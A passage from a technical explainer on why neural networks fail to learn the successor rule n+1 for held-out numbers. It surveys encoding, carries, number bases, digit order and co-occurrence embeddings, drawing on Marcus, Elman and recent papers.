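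With one-hot encoding, the networks learned the training words almost perfectly in most cases, but they rated YY and ZZ no higher than YZ and ZY. The result was the same when each letter was a random vector at right angles to all the others, so encodings that don't overlap are enough to cause the failure, even without the zeros of a one-hot list. When each letter was a random set of three active bits out of 26, so that letters shared bits, the networks rated matching words somewhat higher on average. This effect was much weaker in LSTMs than in simpler feedforward networks, which pass their input through a series of layers without a memory.

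A second experiment varied the overlap. An image recogniser turned pictures of handwritten digits into lists of ten probabilities, and a second network learned from these lists whether two pictures showed the same digit. The second network trained only on digits from 0 to 7 and was tested on 8 and 9. It did better when the recogniser had trained for a single pass through its data than for the 12 passes that gave the best recognition. A good recogniser puts nearly all its probability on one digit, so its output is almost one-hot, while a poor one spreads probability over several digits, so its lists for different digits overlap.

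### The output vector of a number that is never the answer

In the simplest training format, as noted earlier, holding out "42 43" also means that 43 is never a correct answer.

After each training example, gradient descent changes the output vector *w* of a token with probability *p* as follows, where *h* is the hidden state and η is the learning rate:

- if the token was the right answer, *w* changes by +η(1 − *p*)*h*
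- if it was a wrong answer, *w* changes by −η*p* *h*

The vector for 43 only ever gets the second kind of change, which lowers 43's score for the hidden state that produced the change. This also lowers 43's score on the held-out question, "What follows 42?", to the extent that 42's hidden state resembles those of the other numbers. Many output layers also add a learned constant, called a bias, to each token's score whatever the input, and the bias for 43 falls with every example.

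A process of elimination would favour 43 because it is not the answer to any other number. Gradient descent instead lowers the probability the model gives to 43, because 43 never appears as an answer in training.

Held-out accuracy should therefore be below chance, and perplexity should be above N by an amount that depends on when training stops. Each update lowers the score of 43 in proportion to the probability 43 still has, so the updates shrink as that probability falls. If all examples lowered the same score, the probability would fall roughly in inverse proportion to training time, with no lower limit above zero.

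Another reason to expect a perplexity above N is that the random column of an unread number may produce large differences between scores, which amount to confident guesses. If the scores of the N numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the right answer scores no higher on average than any other, the perplexity is about N × *e*^(*s*²/2). In the coin-toss solution described earlier, the wrong answers' scores had a standard deviation of 2. If unread numbers produced the same spread, perplexity would be about 7.4 times N.

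Demeter and Downey's figures show at most a trace of this. Four of the five are above N, but by so little that noise could explain it. An average drop of 2% in the probability of the held-out answers would explain the largest excess, and so would a scatter of about 0.2.

The scatter could be small because networks usually start with small random embeddings. Training enlarges the columns of numbers used as inputs and leaves the others small, so a number never used as an input produces only a faint signal. The weak push on the held-out answers is harder to explain, unless training stopped early or, as suggested earlier, the loss included the first number of each pair or the embeddings were tied.

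Held-out accuracy would test the prediction more directly. The 8-unit network mentioned earlier scored 0%, which fits the prediction. However, a network guessing at random among 100 numbers would also score 0% on ten held-out pairs about nine times out of ten.

The input-side argument needs slightly different assumptions. It still holds if there is a loss on the first number, provided that the input and output vectors are separate and the network reads only a fixed start marker before that number. But if the pairs run together in one long text, the network also reads the second number of each pair before it predicts the start of the next. Reading 42 after "41" then trains the input column for 42, though only to predict whatever pair happens to come next.

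### Marcus and Elman on the training space

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made both parts of this argument in the 1990s, in a dispute over whether the mind uses rules. In 1998 he claimed that the neural networks then popular in psychology "cannot generalize outside the training space". He called the underlying property training independence, meaning that what a network learns about one input or output unit does not affect the connections of another.

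His best-known illustration appears in Marcus (2001), *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*. A learner sees four examples of binary numbers paired with themselves:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

The network then has to give the output for 1111. People answer 1111 because they take the rule to be "copy the input". But the last digit was 0 in every training example, so 1110 fits the data equally well, and Marcus reports that some networks give this answer. The reasons are the same as for number pairs. The last input unit was always off, so its connections never changed, and the last output unit learned only to stay off. In the n+1 experiment, 42 corresponds to that input unit and 43 to that output unit.

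Marcus thought that whether a network generalises a rule depends on how many units it uses for each variable. If a single unit carries the whole value of x, and a single connection leads to the output, the network can only compute functions of the form *mx* + *b*, so it has to generalise. With *m* = 1 and *b* = 1, it computes n+1 for every number. But it could never learn a telephone directory, in which the outputs follow no rule. A network with a separate unit for each value can represent either a rule or a directory, and nothing in its design makes it more likely to learn the rule.

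Jeffrey Elman, who had developed one of the first recurrent networks for predicting words, replied to Marcus in a 1998 conference talk. In the paper version, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, he objects that "outside the training space" can mean two very different things. It can mean a new use of a familiar input, such as "boy" as the object of a verb when it appeared only as a subject in training. It can also mean an input with a feature that never appeared in training, which is like asking a person to see infrared light.

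Elman agreed that networks fail with features they have never experienced, and said that they should. He compared this with an experiment in which kittens raised without seeing horizontal stripes did not develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges. He also accepted that the problem is especially severe for one-hot inputs, where each symbol is a separate feature and the network has to see a symbol before it can respond to it. (He wrote that the connections from an unused input shrink towards zero. This happens with weight decay, but in plain gradient descent they keep their initial values.) He argued that infants seem to do better only because the new items in an experiment are made up of sounds or shapes they know from elsewhere.

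Elman considered new uses of familiar inputs much more interesting, and showed that networks can handle them. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 1,000 sentences of a small artificial language, in which the word "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. The network did not predict "boy" as a possible next word after "the girl talks to" when tested after 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, but it did after 10,000. "Boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the network had formed similar internal representations for all of them, so it applied what it had learned about the others to "boy". Because the inputs were one-hot, this generalisation did not come from overlapping encodings.

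His distinction is useful, but it puts the n+1 test in the unfavourable category. The number 42 seems familiar because it occurs in training as the answer to 41, but as an input it is a feature the network was never trained on.

The mechanism that worked for "boy" would not work for 42, even if 42 had appeared elsewhere in the network's training data. It relies on words that share contexts and can therefore stand in for each other, but no two numbers in the n+1 data have the same successor or the same predecessor. If the network did treat 42 like 41, it would give 41's answer, 42, instead of 43.

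### What transformers can do with new symbols

The dispute concerned 1990s networks, but transformers can learn some rules that apply to symbols they have never seen. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove this for what they call template tasks. A template is a string with blanks that any symbols can fill. In the simplest task, strings of the form αα, such as AA and BB, have the label +1, and those of the form αβ, such as AB, have the label −1. The model must then correctly label strings of symbols that never appeared in training, such as CC and CD.

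They first prove that fully connected networks, which have separate weights for each position in the string, cannot do this. If the templates consist only of blanks and their labels differ, the average error on some unseen string stays above a fixed level, no matter how much data the network gets or how long it trains. The proof uses the same kind of swap as the invariance theorem. Exchanging C and D in the second position turns CC into CD but leaves the training data unchanged, so on average the network gives both strings the same label.

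A transformer uses one embedding matrix for all positions. Its attention mechanism, which decides how much each token should draw on the others, compares tokens by taking dot products of vectors derived from their embeddings. In CC the network compares a vector with itself, and in CD it compares two different vectors. It can detect the difference even if both vectors still have their random initial values. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any task of this kind with numerical labels, provided that no string fits two templates. The error on unseen symbols shrinks as the training set grows and includes a greater variety of symbols. Their proof covers an idealised transformer of unlimited width in which only the last layer is trained.

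This result conflicts with a version of the theorem that Brugiapaglia and colleagues state for recurrent networks that read both letters through the same embedding matrix. They conclude that such networks cannot tell YY from YZ, which seems to be mistaken. The network receives the same random vector twice for YY and two different vectors for YZ, so a network that compares its inputs can tell them apart. The last step of the proof changes the second letter's vector as if it were independent of the first letter's, although both come from the same matrix. The LSTMs in their experiments did fail with one-hot letters, but this is evidence only about those LSTMs. The n+1 argument doesn't rely on this version of the theorem, because the network reads only one number before it answers.

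Transformers have more trouble when the answer is itself a symbol. The simplest such task is copying the input, and in the experiments mentioned earlier, transformers became worse at copying unseen symbols as their embeddings grew. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a small fix. Each attention head, one of several units that carry out attention in parallel, multiplies the vectors it passes on by a matrix of learned weights. They added *b* times the identity matrix to this weight matrix, where *b* is a single trainable number. The identity matrix leaves a vector unchanged, so *b* controls how strongly the head passes on the input as it is. With tied embeddings, an unchanged input vector gives the highest score to the input token itself, so training on any symbol can teach the network to copy all of them. Like the proof of the failure, their proof concerns the start of training, when the loss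 on an unseen symbol begins to fall with the fix but not without it.

No such repair exists for n+1 when the tokens have random vectors. Copying always means making the output vector equal the input vector, so a single number can switch it on for every symbol. Going from 42 to 43 means turning one random vector into another, and nothing about the two vectors shows that the numbers are consecutive.

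Randomly renaming the symbols in a copying task doesn't change the rule, which is still to repeat the input, but randomly renaming the numbers turns n+1 into an arbitrary list of pairs. For a network that receives each whole number as a single token, n+1 is always such a list. Transformers can learn rules about which symbols match, but the tokens for 42 and 43 don't match in any respect. The fact that 43 follows 42 is specific to those two tokens.

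### Tied embeddings and chains of pairs

With tied embeddings, each number has one vector for both input and output. Training on "41 42" changes 42's vector, so the network learns something about 42 even when "42 43" is missing from training. The theorem of Brugiapaglia and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a number's input vector has no other role.

The pairs now form a chain, because "41 42" and "42 43" share a vector, as do "42 43" and "43 44". A network might in principle use these links to put all the numbers in order. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that transformers and other sequence models do something very similar when trained on pairs of linked points from a graph, with each point as a single token. The vectors came to reflect the shape of the whole graph,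 and points several links apart had similar vectors even though they had never appeared together. This contradicts the usual view that a model stores such pairs as a lookup table over arbitrary vectors.

The main graphs had many separate paths leading from a central point. Given the end of a path, the model had to predict the first point after the centre, up to ten links away. It trained on all the links and three-quarters of the paths, and was tested on the remaining paths. It reached up to 100% accuracy on graphs with as many as 50,000 points. In a separate experiment, the model trained on the links alone, and its vectors still reflected the paths.

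This happened even though a lookup table is easier to find. On small graphs, wide models could store the links in a table after two steps of gradient descent, whereas the geometric arrangement took about 100. The arrangement also saves little or no space. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that, for chains and other sparse graphs, a table takes at most twice as much space. So the lack of any saving in the n+1 data, noted earlier, does not by itself prevent a network from putting numbers in order.

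They link the arrangement to the leading eigenvectors of the graph's negative Laplacian, a matrix that describes how its points are connected. These eigenvectors are patterns of values that change as little as possible between connected points. For a complete chain of N numbers, the most important pattern gives the number *j* the value cos(π(*j* − ½)/N), which falls steadily from one end of the chain to the other. A network whose vectors followed this pattern would contain a number line built only from pairs of arbitrary symbols.

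However, Noroozizadeh and colleagues held out only paths in their tests, so every link was in the training data. For numbers, the equivalent would be to train on all the pairs from "1 2" to "99 100" and then ask which number comes five places after 42. Demeter and Downey held out the links themselves. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that, in their task, a model could not infer a missing link from the rest of the data.

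Two other differences make their results even harder to apply to n+1. On the large graphs, the model had to be trained on every link in both directions to find paths, which would mean training on "42 41" as well as "41 42". And in the simplest form of geometric storage, a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the input's, which is the same in both directions, so 41 would score about as high after 42 as 43 would. The network needs some other mechanism to distinguish the next number from the previous one. When the input and output vectors were separate, neighbouring points often ended up far apart, while points two links away ended up close together.

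Missing pairs are a more basic obstacle because they break the chain. Suppose training covers the numbers from 1 to 100 but leaves out the nine pairs that cross from one ten to the next, from "10 11" and "20 21" through to "90 91". The remaining pairs form ten separate runs: 1 to 10, 11 to 20, and so on. The eigenvectors for this broken chain show which run a number belongs to and where it lies within that run, but not the order of the runs.

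A version of the invariance argument shows that no other method would do better. We can swap the run from 11 to 20 with the run from 31 to 40, so that 11 trades places with 31, 12 with 32 and so on, in both inputs and answers. This only rearranges the training pairs, so the data set stays the same. If the network starts from random weights that treat all tokens alike, it must therefore give 11 and 31 the same probability after 10, on average. The same is true of 21, 41 and the first numbers of the other runs. Since these nine numbers have equal average probabilities, 11 gets at most one-ninth on average.

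This argument holds for tied and separate embeddings, for LSTMs and transformers, and for networks with a loss on either number or both. It requires the pairs to come in random order, since a training file in counting order would show which run comes next. If the held-out pairs are chosen at random, the runs differ in length and only those of equal length can be exchanged, but the length of a run still doesn't indicate what comes after it.

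## What changes when numbers are written in digits

The numbers 4,217 and 9,857 have nothing in common when each is a single token. In digits, both end in 7, so a network that has learned to turn a final 7 into an 8 can get both 4,218 and 9,858 from the same step. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, and each appears very often in training, in both inputs and outputs. A held-out number is then a new combination of familiar tokens rather than a token with untrained weights. About 10,000 of the numbers up to 100,000 end in 7, so if one is left out of training, the network still has thousands of other examples of the same step.

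### Adding one digit by digit

The procedure for n+1 starts at the last digit:

1. If the digit is not 9, replace it with the next digit up, copy everything to its left, and stop.
2. If the digit is 9, write 0, move one place to the left and go back to step 1.
3. If no digits remain, write a 1 at the front.

With 4,217, the procedure turns the 7 into an 8 and stops. With 3,999, it turns the three 9s into 0s, from right to left, and then turns the 3 into a 4, which gives 4,000. The 1 that moves left through the 9s is called the carry.

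Let *d*₀ be the last digit, *d*₁ the one before it, and so on, and let *c*ᵢ be the carry into place *i*. The procedure adds one to the last digit, so *c*₀ = 1. The new digit in place *i* is (*d*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ) mod 10. The next carry, *c*ᵢ₊₁, is 1 if *d*ᵢ = 9 and *c*ᵢ = 1, and 0 otherwise.

When numbers are written in digits, the rule for n+1 fits in a table with 20 entries, two for each digit, with and without a carry. If each number is a single token, the table needs a separate entry for every number. But a network that reads digits also has to work out which entry to use, and this can depend on digits far away. For example, 3,998 becomes 3,999 and 3,999 becomes 4,000, so the first digit of the answer changes even though the inputs differ only in their last digit.

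### Why long carries are rare in training data

One number in ten ends in 9, one in a hundred ends in 99, and one in 10^*k* ends in at least *k* 9s. A training set of 10,000 random six-digit numbers therefore has about ten that end in 999 and one that ends in 9999. A network that could carry through two 9s but failed on every longer run would still get 99.9% of random held-out numbers right. An ordinary test would hardly reveal this failure, so researchers who want to measure long carries have to build test sets that contain more of them.

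The same thing happens when two long numbers are added. A column passes on whatever carry it receives if its two digits sum to 9, which random digits do one time in ten. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, point out that a model can therefore take the short cut of looking only at the *w* columns to the right, which misses the source of the carry with a probability of just 10^−*w*. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports something close to this short cut, with *w* = 1, in the language models Gemma and Mistral. On three-digit sums, they tended to get the leading digit right if the next column determined the carry, and often got it wrong if they needed to look two columns ahead.

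In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models from 2025 on sums with up to 100 digits. The models made their carrying mistakes mostly in borderline cases, where a column adds up to exactly 9, just too little to carry, or exactly 10, just enough. When 1 is added to a number ending in 9s, each of those 9s makes a column that adds up to exactly 10, so every carry is borderline. The mistakes looked largely independent, so a sum with *k* borderline carries comes out right with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of failing on one. If this also held for n+1, a model that failed on 5% of borderline carries would be right on 95% of numbers ending in a single 9 but only 77% of those ending in five 9s.

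### Gupta and Varma's two networks

The most direct comparison of whole-number symbols and digits on n+1 comes from research on children. Children first memorise a count list, the number words in order, up to some highest number. They don't understand that every number has a successor until they are about five and a half or six. Some psychologists think children learn this from the rules for naming numbers, in which "twenty-one, twenty-two" repeats the pattern of "one, two".

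Gupta and Varma (2023), in *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, modelled these two stages with two small feedforward networks. The count-list network had a separate input and output unit for each number, like a child who has learned the list by heart. The place-value network had ten units for the tens digit and ten for the ones digit, like a child who knows how number names are built. Gupta and Varma used the 99 pairs from "0 1" to "98 99" and ran each network 25 times, each time training it on a random 80% of the pairs and testing it on the rest.

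| | Count-list network | Place-value network |
|---|---|---|
| Input units | 99, one per number | 20, ten per digit |
| Output units | 99, one per number | 20, ten per digit |
| Hidden layers | one, with 8 units | three, with 8 units each |
| Passes through the data | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 93% |
| Test accuracy | 0% | 24% |

The count-list network scored 0% on the test in all 25 runs, getting none of about 500 held-out answers right. Uniform guessing among 99 numbers would get about five right on average, and would get none right only about 0.6% of the time. The network only predicted the second number of each pair and had separate input and output weights, so the result supports the earlier prediction that gradient descent pushes held-out answers below chance in this format.

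Gupta and Varma nevertheless conclude that the count-list network learned "a continuous and approximate notion of number", having found that its average answers lie close to a straight line. A network that only memorised would produce almost the same line. Each number was in the training set in about four runs out of five, and the network then answered correctly. If its answers in the remaining runs had nothing to do with the input and averaged 50, its mean answer would be 0.8 times the correct one plus 10. The line in the paper works out at 0.81 times the correct answer plus 8.9. (This assumes that the paper swaps the two axes. As printed, the line would have the network answer 112 when the correct answer is 99, which is impossible.)

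### What happened at the tens boundaries

Gupta and Varma measured how similar each network's internal representations of a number and its successor were, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the place-value network, the average fell from 0.74 when both numbers had the same tens digit to 0.65 when the step crossed into a new ten, as from 29 to 30. The count-list network averaged 0.65 in both cases.

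Gupta and Varma then reduced the last hidden layer to a two-dimensional map and drew an arrow from each number ending in 9 to its successor. In the place-value network, these arrows were long and pointed in roughly the same direction, with an average spread of 31 degrees. In the count-list network, they were about a quarter as long, with a spread of 57 degrees. Gupta and Varma interpret crossing a tens boundary as adding much the same vector each time.

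Some of this may come from the encoding rather than from training. The inputs for 28 and 29 share an active unit, the one for a tens digit of 2, but those for 29 and 30 share none. Even an untrained network would probably represent 29 and 30 less alike than 28 and 29. The arrows would also point in similar directions because they all involve the same change in the ones digit, from 9 to 0. Gupta and Varma do not report the same measurements for an untrained network, so it is hard to tell how much training added.

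Gupta and Varma also trained the place-value network the way a child's counting range grows, starting with 0 to 19 and adding about 20 numbers every 1,000 passes. Its answers for small numbers kept improving as it trained on larger ones. It did badly on 81 to 99, even after another 1,000 passes through all the data. They suggest that learning one range well may require training on the range above it as well.

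### Why 24% is still low

Carries don't cause most of the errors. Only nine of the 99 numbers need one, so a network that always copied the tens digit and added one to the ones digit would score about 91%. The digits in the test were also familiar from training, where each tens digit appeared with about eight of the ten possible ones digits on average.

A more likely reason is that the network did not learn to treat the two digits separately. All 20 inputs feed into the same eight hidden units, and nothing in the design makes the network more likely to keep the 4 in 42 and turn the 2 into a 3 than to learn an answer for 4 and 2 together. The network also has to get both digits right, so if it got each one right half the time, independently, it would score 25%. Its accuracy was 93% even on the training data, which suggests that it had trouble passing two digits through three layers of eight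 units.

The design also gives the network no way to apply what it has learned in the ones place to the tens place. The step from 7 to 8 involves different units in each place, and the data contain only one example of it in the tens place, "79 80". If that pair is held out, the network has no example of the step in the tens place. A transformer that reads digits as tokens uses the same embedding for 7 in every place, so at least some of what it learns about 7 in one place can carry over to another.

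The score may slightly overstate how well the network generalises, because Gupta and Varma chose its design and settings from many they tried, partly by accuracy, without a separate validation set. They also warn that the two networks solve formally different tasks, since one picks a single answer out of 99 and the other picks two digits. The result shows that digits make some generalisation possible, but an experiment with 79 pairs and a small feedforward network is little guide to how much data a transformer would need.

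### How the base changes the data a transformer needs

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, measured this for a related rule, one step of the Collatz sequence. A transformer read the digits of a whole number n from 1 to 200,000 and wrote the digits of n/2 if n was even or 3n+1 if n was odd. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

The experiment compared six bases. Base 6 uses only the digits 0 to 5, and each place is worth six times the place to its right. For each base, Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained models on sets of different sizes and found how many distinct integers a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on held-out numbers within 30,000 training steps. With fewer integers, the models still fitted their training sets early, but their held-out accuracy rose slowly (grokking) or stayed below 90%.

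| Base | Integers needed (average of two runs) | Carry measure | Digits in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 410 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 1,701 | 0 | 5 |
| 24 | 2,025 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 | 5,464 | 1/16 | 5 |
| 8 | 6,229 | 1/8 | 6 |
| 2 | 7,329 | 1/2 | 18 |

With 64,000 integers, models in every base were almost perfect. The base therefore affected how much data the models needed, but not whether they could learn the rule.

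The carry measure in the table describes how much a digit's outgoing carry depends on its incoming carry. When 3n+1 is computed in base *b*, a digit *d* with incoming carry *c* produces an outgoing carry of ⌊(3*d* + *c*)/*b*⌋, where *c* is 0, 1 or 2 and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Because 3*d* is a multiple of 3, adding at most 2 never brings it up to the next multiple of 6. In base 6, the outgoing carry therefore depends only on the digit, and changing the last digit of n can change at most the last two digits of the answer.

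When a number is multiplied by 3 in base 8, the digit 5 gives 15 without an incoming carry and passes on 1, but with an incoming carry of 1 it gives 16 and passes on 2. The carry from the digit 2 also depends on the incoming carry, because an incoming 2 raises its result from 6 to 8, which passes on 1 instead of 0. A run of such digits can relay a change from the end of the number to the front.

Formally, *P*_c is the distribution of the outgoing carry when the incoming carry is *c* and the digit *d* is drawn uniformly from all the digits. The carry measure η₁ is the largest total variation distance between any two of these distributions. This distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In base 8, the digits 0 to 7 produce outgoing carries of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 when the incoming carry is 0. When the incoming carry is 1, only the result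 for the digit 5 changes, so one-eighth of the probability moves. No other pair of incoming carries gives a larger distance, so η₁ = 1/8. The measure is zero whenever the base *b* is divisible by 3, and 1/*b* in the other bases tested.

### The comparisons planned before training

Input length was the obvious alternative to the carry explanation, since numbers are shorter in a higher base. Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez wrote down three comparisons to distinguish them. If length mattered most, base 6 should need more integers than base 8 or base 16 because its inputs are longer, while base 12 and base 16 should need about the same number. By the carry measure, base 6 should need fewer integers than base 8 or base 16, and base 12 should need fewer than base 16.

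The carry measure correctly predicted all three comparisons. Base 6 needed about 15 times fewer integers than base 8 and 13 times fewer than base 16, and base 12 needed about three times fewer than base 16. The differences between runs of the same base were tiny in comparison.

All the easy bases were multiples of 3, though, so something else about such bases might have helped. Gomezjurado Gonzalez therefore replaced 3n+1 with 5n+1, for which the carry measure is zero in bases divisible by 5. Base 10 now needed fewer than 500 integers, while base 6 went from about 400 to about 10,000. Bases 6 and 12 were again easier than the others for whole-number division by 3, and base 6 remained easier than base 8 both in models with a quarter as many weights and in models with four times as many. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) had already reported a similar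 effect in small networks that added three-digit numbers in bases 3 to 5. The networks learned some artificial carry rules much better than others.

The errors also fit the explanation. In bases 2, 8 and 16, models trained on slightly too few integers were nearly perfect on even numbers, for which each digit of n/2 depends on only two neighbouring digits of n. They did much worse on odd numbers. In bases 8 and 16, their accuracy on odd numbers fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. This analysis was not planned in advance.

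The carry measure is zero for bases 6, 12 and 24, so it cannot explain why base 6 needed only about a quarter as many integers as base 12. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that this order follows the number of different digits in each base, which would make sense if a small training set has to cover every digit in enough combinations.

The paper also gives a reason for caution about the tens boundaries in Gupta and Varma's network. In base 8, a simple classifier could perfectly read the remainder of n divided by 16 from a transformer's internal states, whether or not the transformer had been trained, because the last two digits of the input already determine the remainder.

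### The carry measure for n+1

Gomezjurado Gonzalez does not apply the measure to n+1, but the calculation is short. A digit passes on a carry of 1 only if the incoming carry is 1 and the digit is the highest one, *b* − 1. A random digit is *b* − 1 with probability 1/*b*, so η₁ = 1/*b*, which is 1/10 in decimal and 1/2 in binary.

Adding 1 can produce a long chain of carries in any base, because a carry passes through every digit that is the largest in that base, as in 999 + 1 in decimal. Such chains can't occur for 3n+1 in base 6 or 5n+1 in decimal, where the carry out of a digit doesn't depend on the carry into it. By this measure, 5n+1 is easier than n+1 in decimal. This doesn't mean a model would need thousands of examples to learn n+1, since most digits of the answer are copied from n.

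A larger base makes carries rarer but gives the model more steps to learn. Some commercial models, including GPT-5, split numbers into groups of three digits, which is much like counting in base 1,000. Only one group in a thousand then passes on a carry, but the model has to learn 1,000 different steps for the last group instead of ten. A random training set of 1,000 pairs has about 100 examples of each last-digit step in base 10. In base 1,000, it has an average of one example per step, and about 370 steps have none. If the base is larger than every number in the data, there are no carries. Every number is then a single symbol, as in Demeter and Downey's experiment, and the training pairs no longer help the model predict the held-out ones.

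Tokens of uneven length make arithmetic even harder to learn. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned a pretrained transformer with 220 million weights on 1,000 additions. The model failed completely on five-digit numbers with its usual tokens, which might split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2". It did much better with one token per digit. When they also put a marker after each digit to show its place value, accuracy was close to 100% for numbers of up to 15 digits.

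### Writing the last digit first

Language models normally write from left to right. To add 1 to 3,999, a model has to write the 4 before any of the 0s, so it must work out in a single step that all the remaining digits are 9s. If it writes the answer backwards, as 0004, each digit depends only on the input digit in the same place and on whether there is a carry. The carry continues only if the model has just changed a 9 to a 0, so the model can tell from the previous digit whether to carry.

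Writing the last digit of the answer first was already a familiar technique by 2023. Maltoni and Ferrara's transformer for binary sums did this, and training took far longer in the normal order. The order of the input digits made no difference, because the model has access to the whole input before it starts writing. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer with about 10 million weights needed far fewer examples of three-digit addition when the answers were reversed. With answers in the normal order, it never reached 100% accuracy. To offset the rarity of carries, they also trained on equal numbers of sums with no, one, two and three carries. Together with a better balance of short and long numbers, this raised accuracy.

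The order matters most when a sum has a long chain of carries. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sums specially built to have chains of up to 20 carries. Models that wrote the last digit first were nearly perfect at every length, while those that used the normal order fell to 80% on the longest chains. In *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) searched for good orders automatically, by checking which ones made the loss fall fastest in a short training run. For multiplication, the search arrived at last digit first.

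These experiments trained a separate model for each digit order, so they can't distinguish the order's effect on learning from its effect on writing the answer. Kim and No could distinguish the two because they used masked diffusion models, which can fill in blanks in any order. Their small model added 32-digit numbers. On sums with carry chains of 28 columns or more, it got 99.2% right when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, and 100% right when it used the same weights but started from the last digit.

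The gap grew when training itself favoured confident predictions. With one such method, accuracy was 90.8% when the model filled in digits in order of confidence and 100% when it started from the last digit. The wrong answers were off by one at the top of the chain of carries, where the model had often chosen a digit before filling in the columns below. LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion weights, similarly failed on 8.5% of 200 sums in order of confidence and on none from the last digit.

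Writing digits backwards does not always help. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers to add four numbers below 1,000 and found that they learned faster in the normal order. In both orders, the models learned the highest digit first and the last digit last. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the first digit of any one of the four numbers helps predict the first digit of the sum, while no single input digit helps predict the lower digits. When they replaced the highest digit of every training answer with a random one, the models did not learn the lower digits.

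*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports the opposite for sums of two five-digit numbers, where the loss fell more slowly on the higher digits because they depend on carries. For three-digit sums, *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) found that order made hardly any difference to a pretrained model, which scored 99.3% in the normal order and 99.8% in reverse. The best order evidently depends on the task, and perhaps on what the model had already learned.

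A model can also get more room to compute carries without changing the order of the digits. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), putting a space token between digits raised a small transformer's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 1% to 89%. Almost all the remaining errors were off by one, as expected from a wrong carry.

None of these studies tested n+1, which differs from the sums of Zhao and colleagues in that its last digit depends only on the last digit of n, and in nine numbers out of ten the other digits stay the same. A model therefore has a strong signal for learning every digit, whichever end it starts from. The order should matter mainly for numbers such as 3,999, which are rare in a random training set.

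## How number order enters embeddings from ordinary text

In the n+1 data, no two numbers share a successor or a predecessor, but in ordinary text, 42 and 43 appear near many of the same words and numbers. Either can be a person's age, for example, and a column of figures that contains one may well contain the other. A model trained on text can therefore learn that 42 and 43 are alike even if it never reads one straight after the other.

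The difference affects training from the first steps. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, analyse how embeddings change in a transformer whose weights all start out small. At first, the vector for the number n moves mainly in the direction

Σ P(v | n) *u*(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v, P(v | n) is how often v comes next after n in the training data, and *u*(v) is the output vector of v. (A second term initially points the same way for every token.) With isolated pairs, the sum has a single term. The vector for 42 moves towards the output vector of 43, and the vector for 43 moves towards that of 44, which is an unrelated random direction. In text, the sum includes words such as "years" and "percent", which follow 42 about as often as they follow 43, so the two vectors move in similar directions.

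Yao and colleagues also counted which tokens follow each number in a corpus of 36 billion tokens. When they reduced these next-token distributions to a two-dimensional map, without using a language model, the numbers lay along a continuous curve in roughly numerical order. They show this only as a plot and do not measure how many numbers are out of place.

### Why co-occurrence produces waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) explains how such an order can become precise positions in the embedding space. The theory covers methods such as GloVe and word2vec, which learn a vector for each word only from how often words appear near each other.

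Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P_i be the overall probability of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The embedding methods choose vectors whose dot products come close to

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / P_i P_j)

which is positive for words that appear together more often than chance.

The central assumption is that, for an ordered set such as months or years, M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j. The words 41 and 43 would then be as closely associated as 77 and 79. Write C(*a*) for the value of M at distance *a*, and suppose for now that the N numbers form a circle, with the first following the last. Take a wave cos(*kj*) that fits a whole number of times around the circle, and multiply the table M by it. For number *i*, the result is

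Σ C(*a*) cos(*k*(*i* + *a*)) = cos(*ki*) Σ C(*a*) cos(*ka*) − sin(*ki*) Σ C(*a*) sin(*ka*)

where *a* runs over all steps around the circle. The last sum is zero, because a step forwards cancels an equal step backwards. Multiplying by the table therefore returns the same wave, scaled by λ = Σ C(*a*) cos(*ka*). The same holds for sine waves. In other words, the waves are eigenvectors of the table. The embedding methods build their vectors from eigenvectors, so the vector for number *j* is

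√(2/N) × [√λ₁ cos(2π*j*/N), √λ₁ sin(2π*j*/N), √λ₂ cos(4π*j*/N), √λ₂ sin(4π*j*/N), …]

apart from a choice of axes and the average of all the vectors. The first two entries place the numbers on a circle, and the next two go around it twice as fast. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slow waves have the largest λ and dominate the vector.

### Adding one as a rotation

Each pair of cosine and sine entries works like one of the dials described earlier, except that here the statistics of text would produce it. Adding one to any number turns the first dial by 2π/N and the second by twice that angle.

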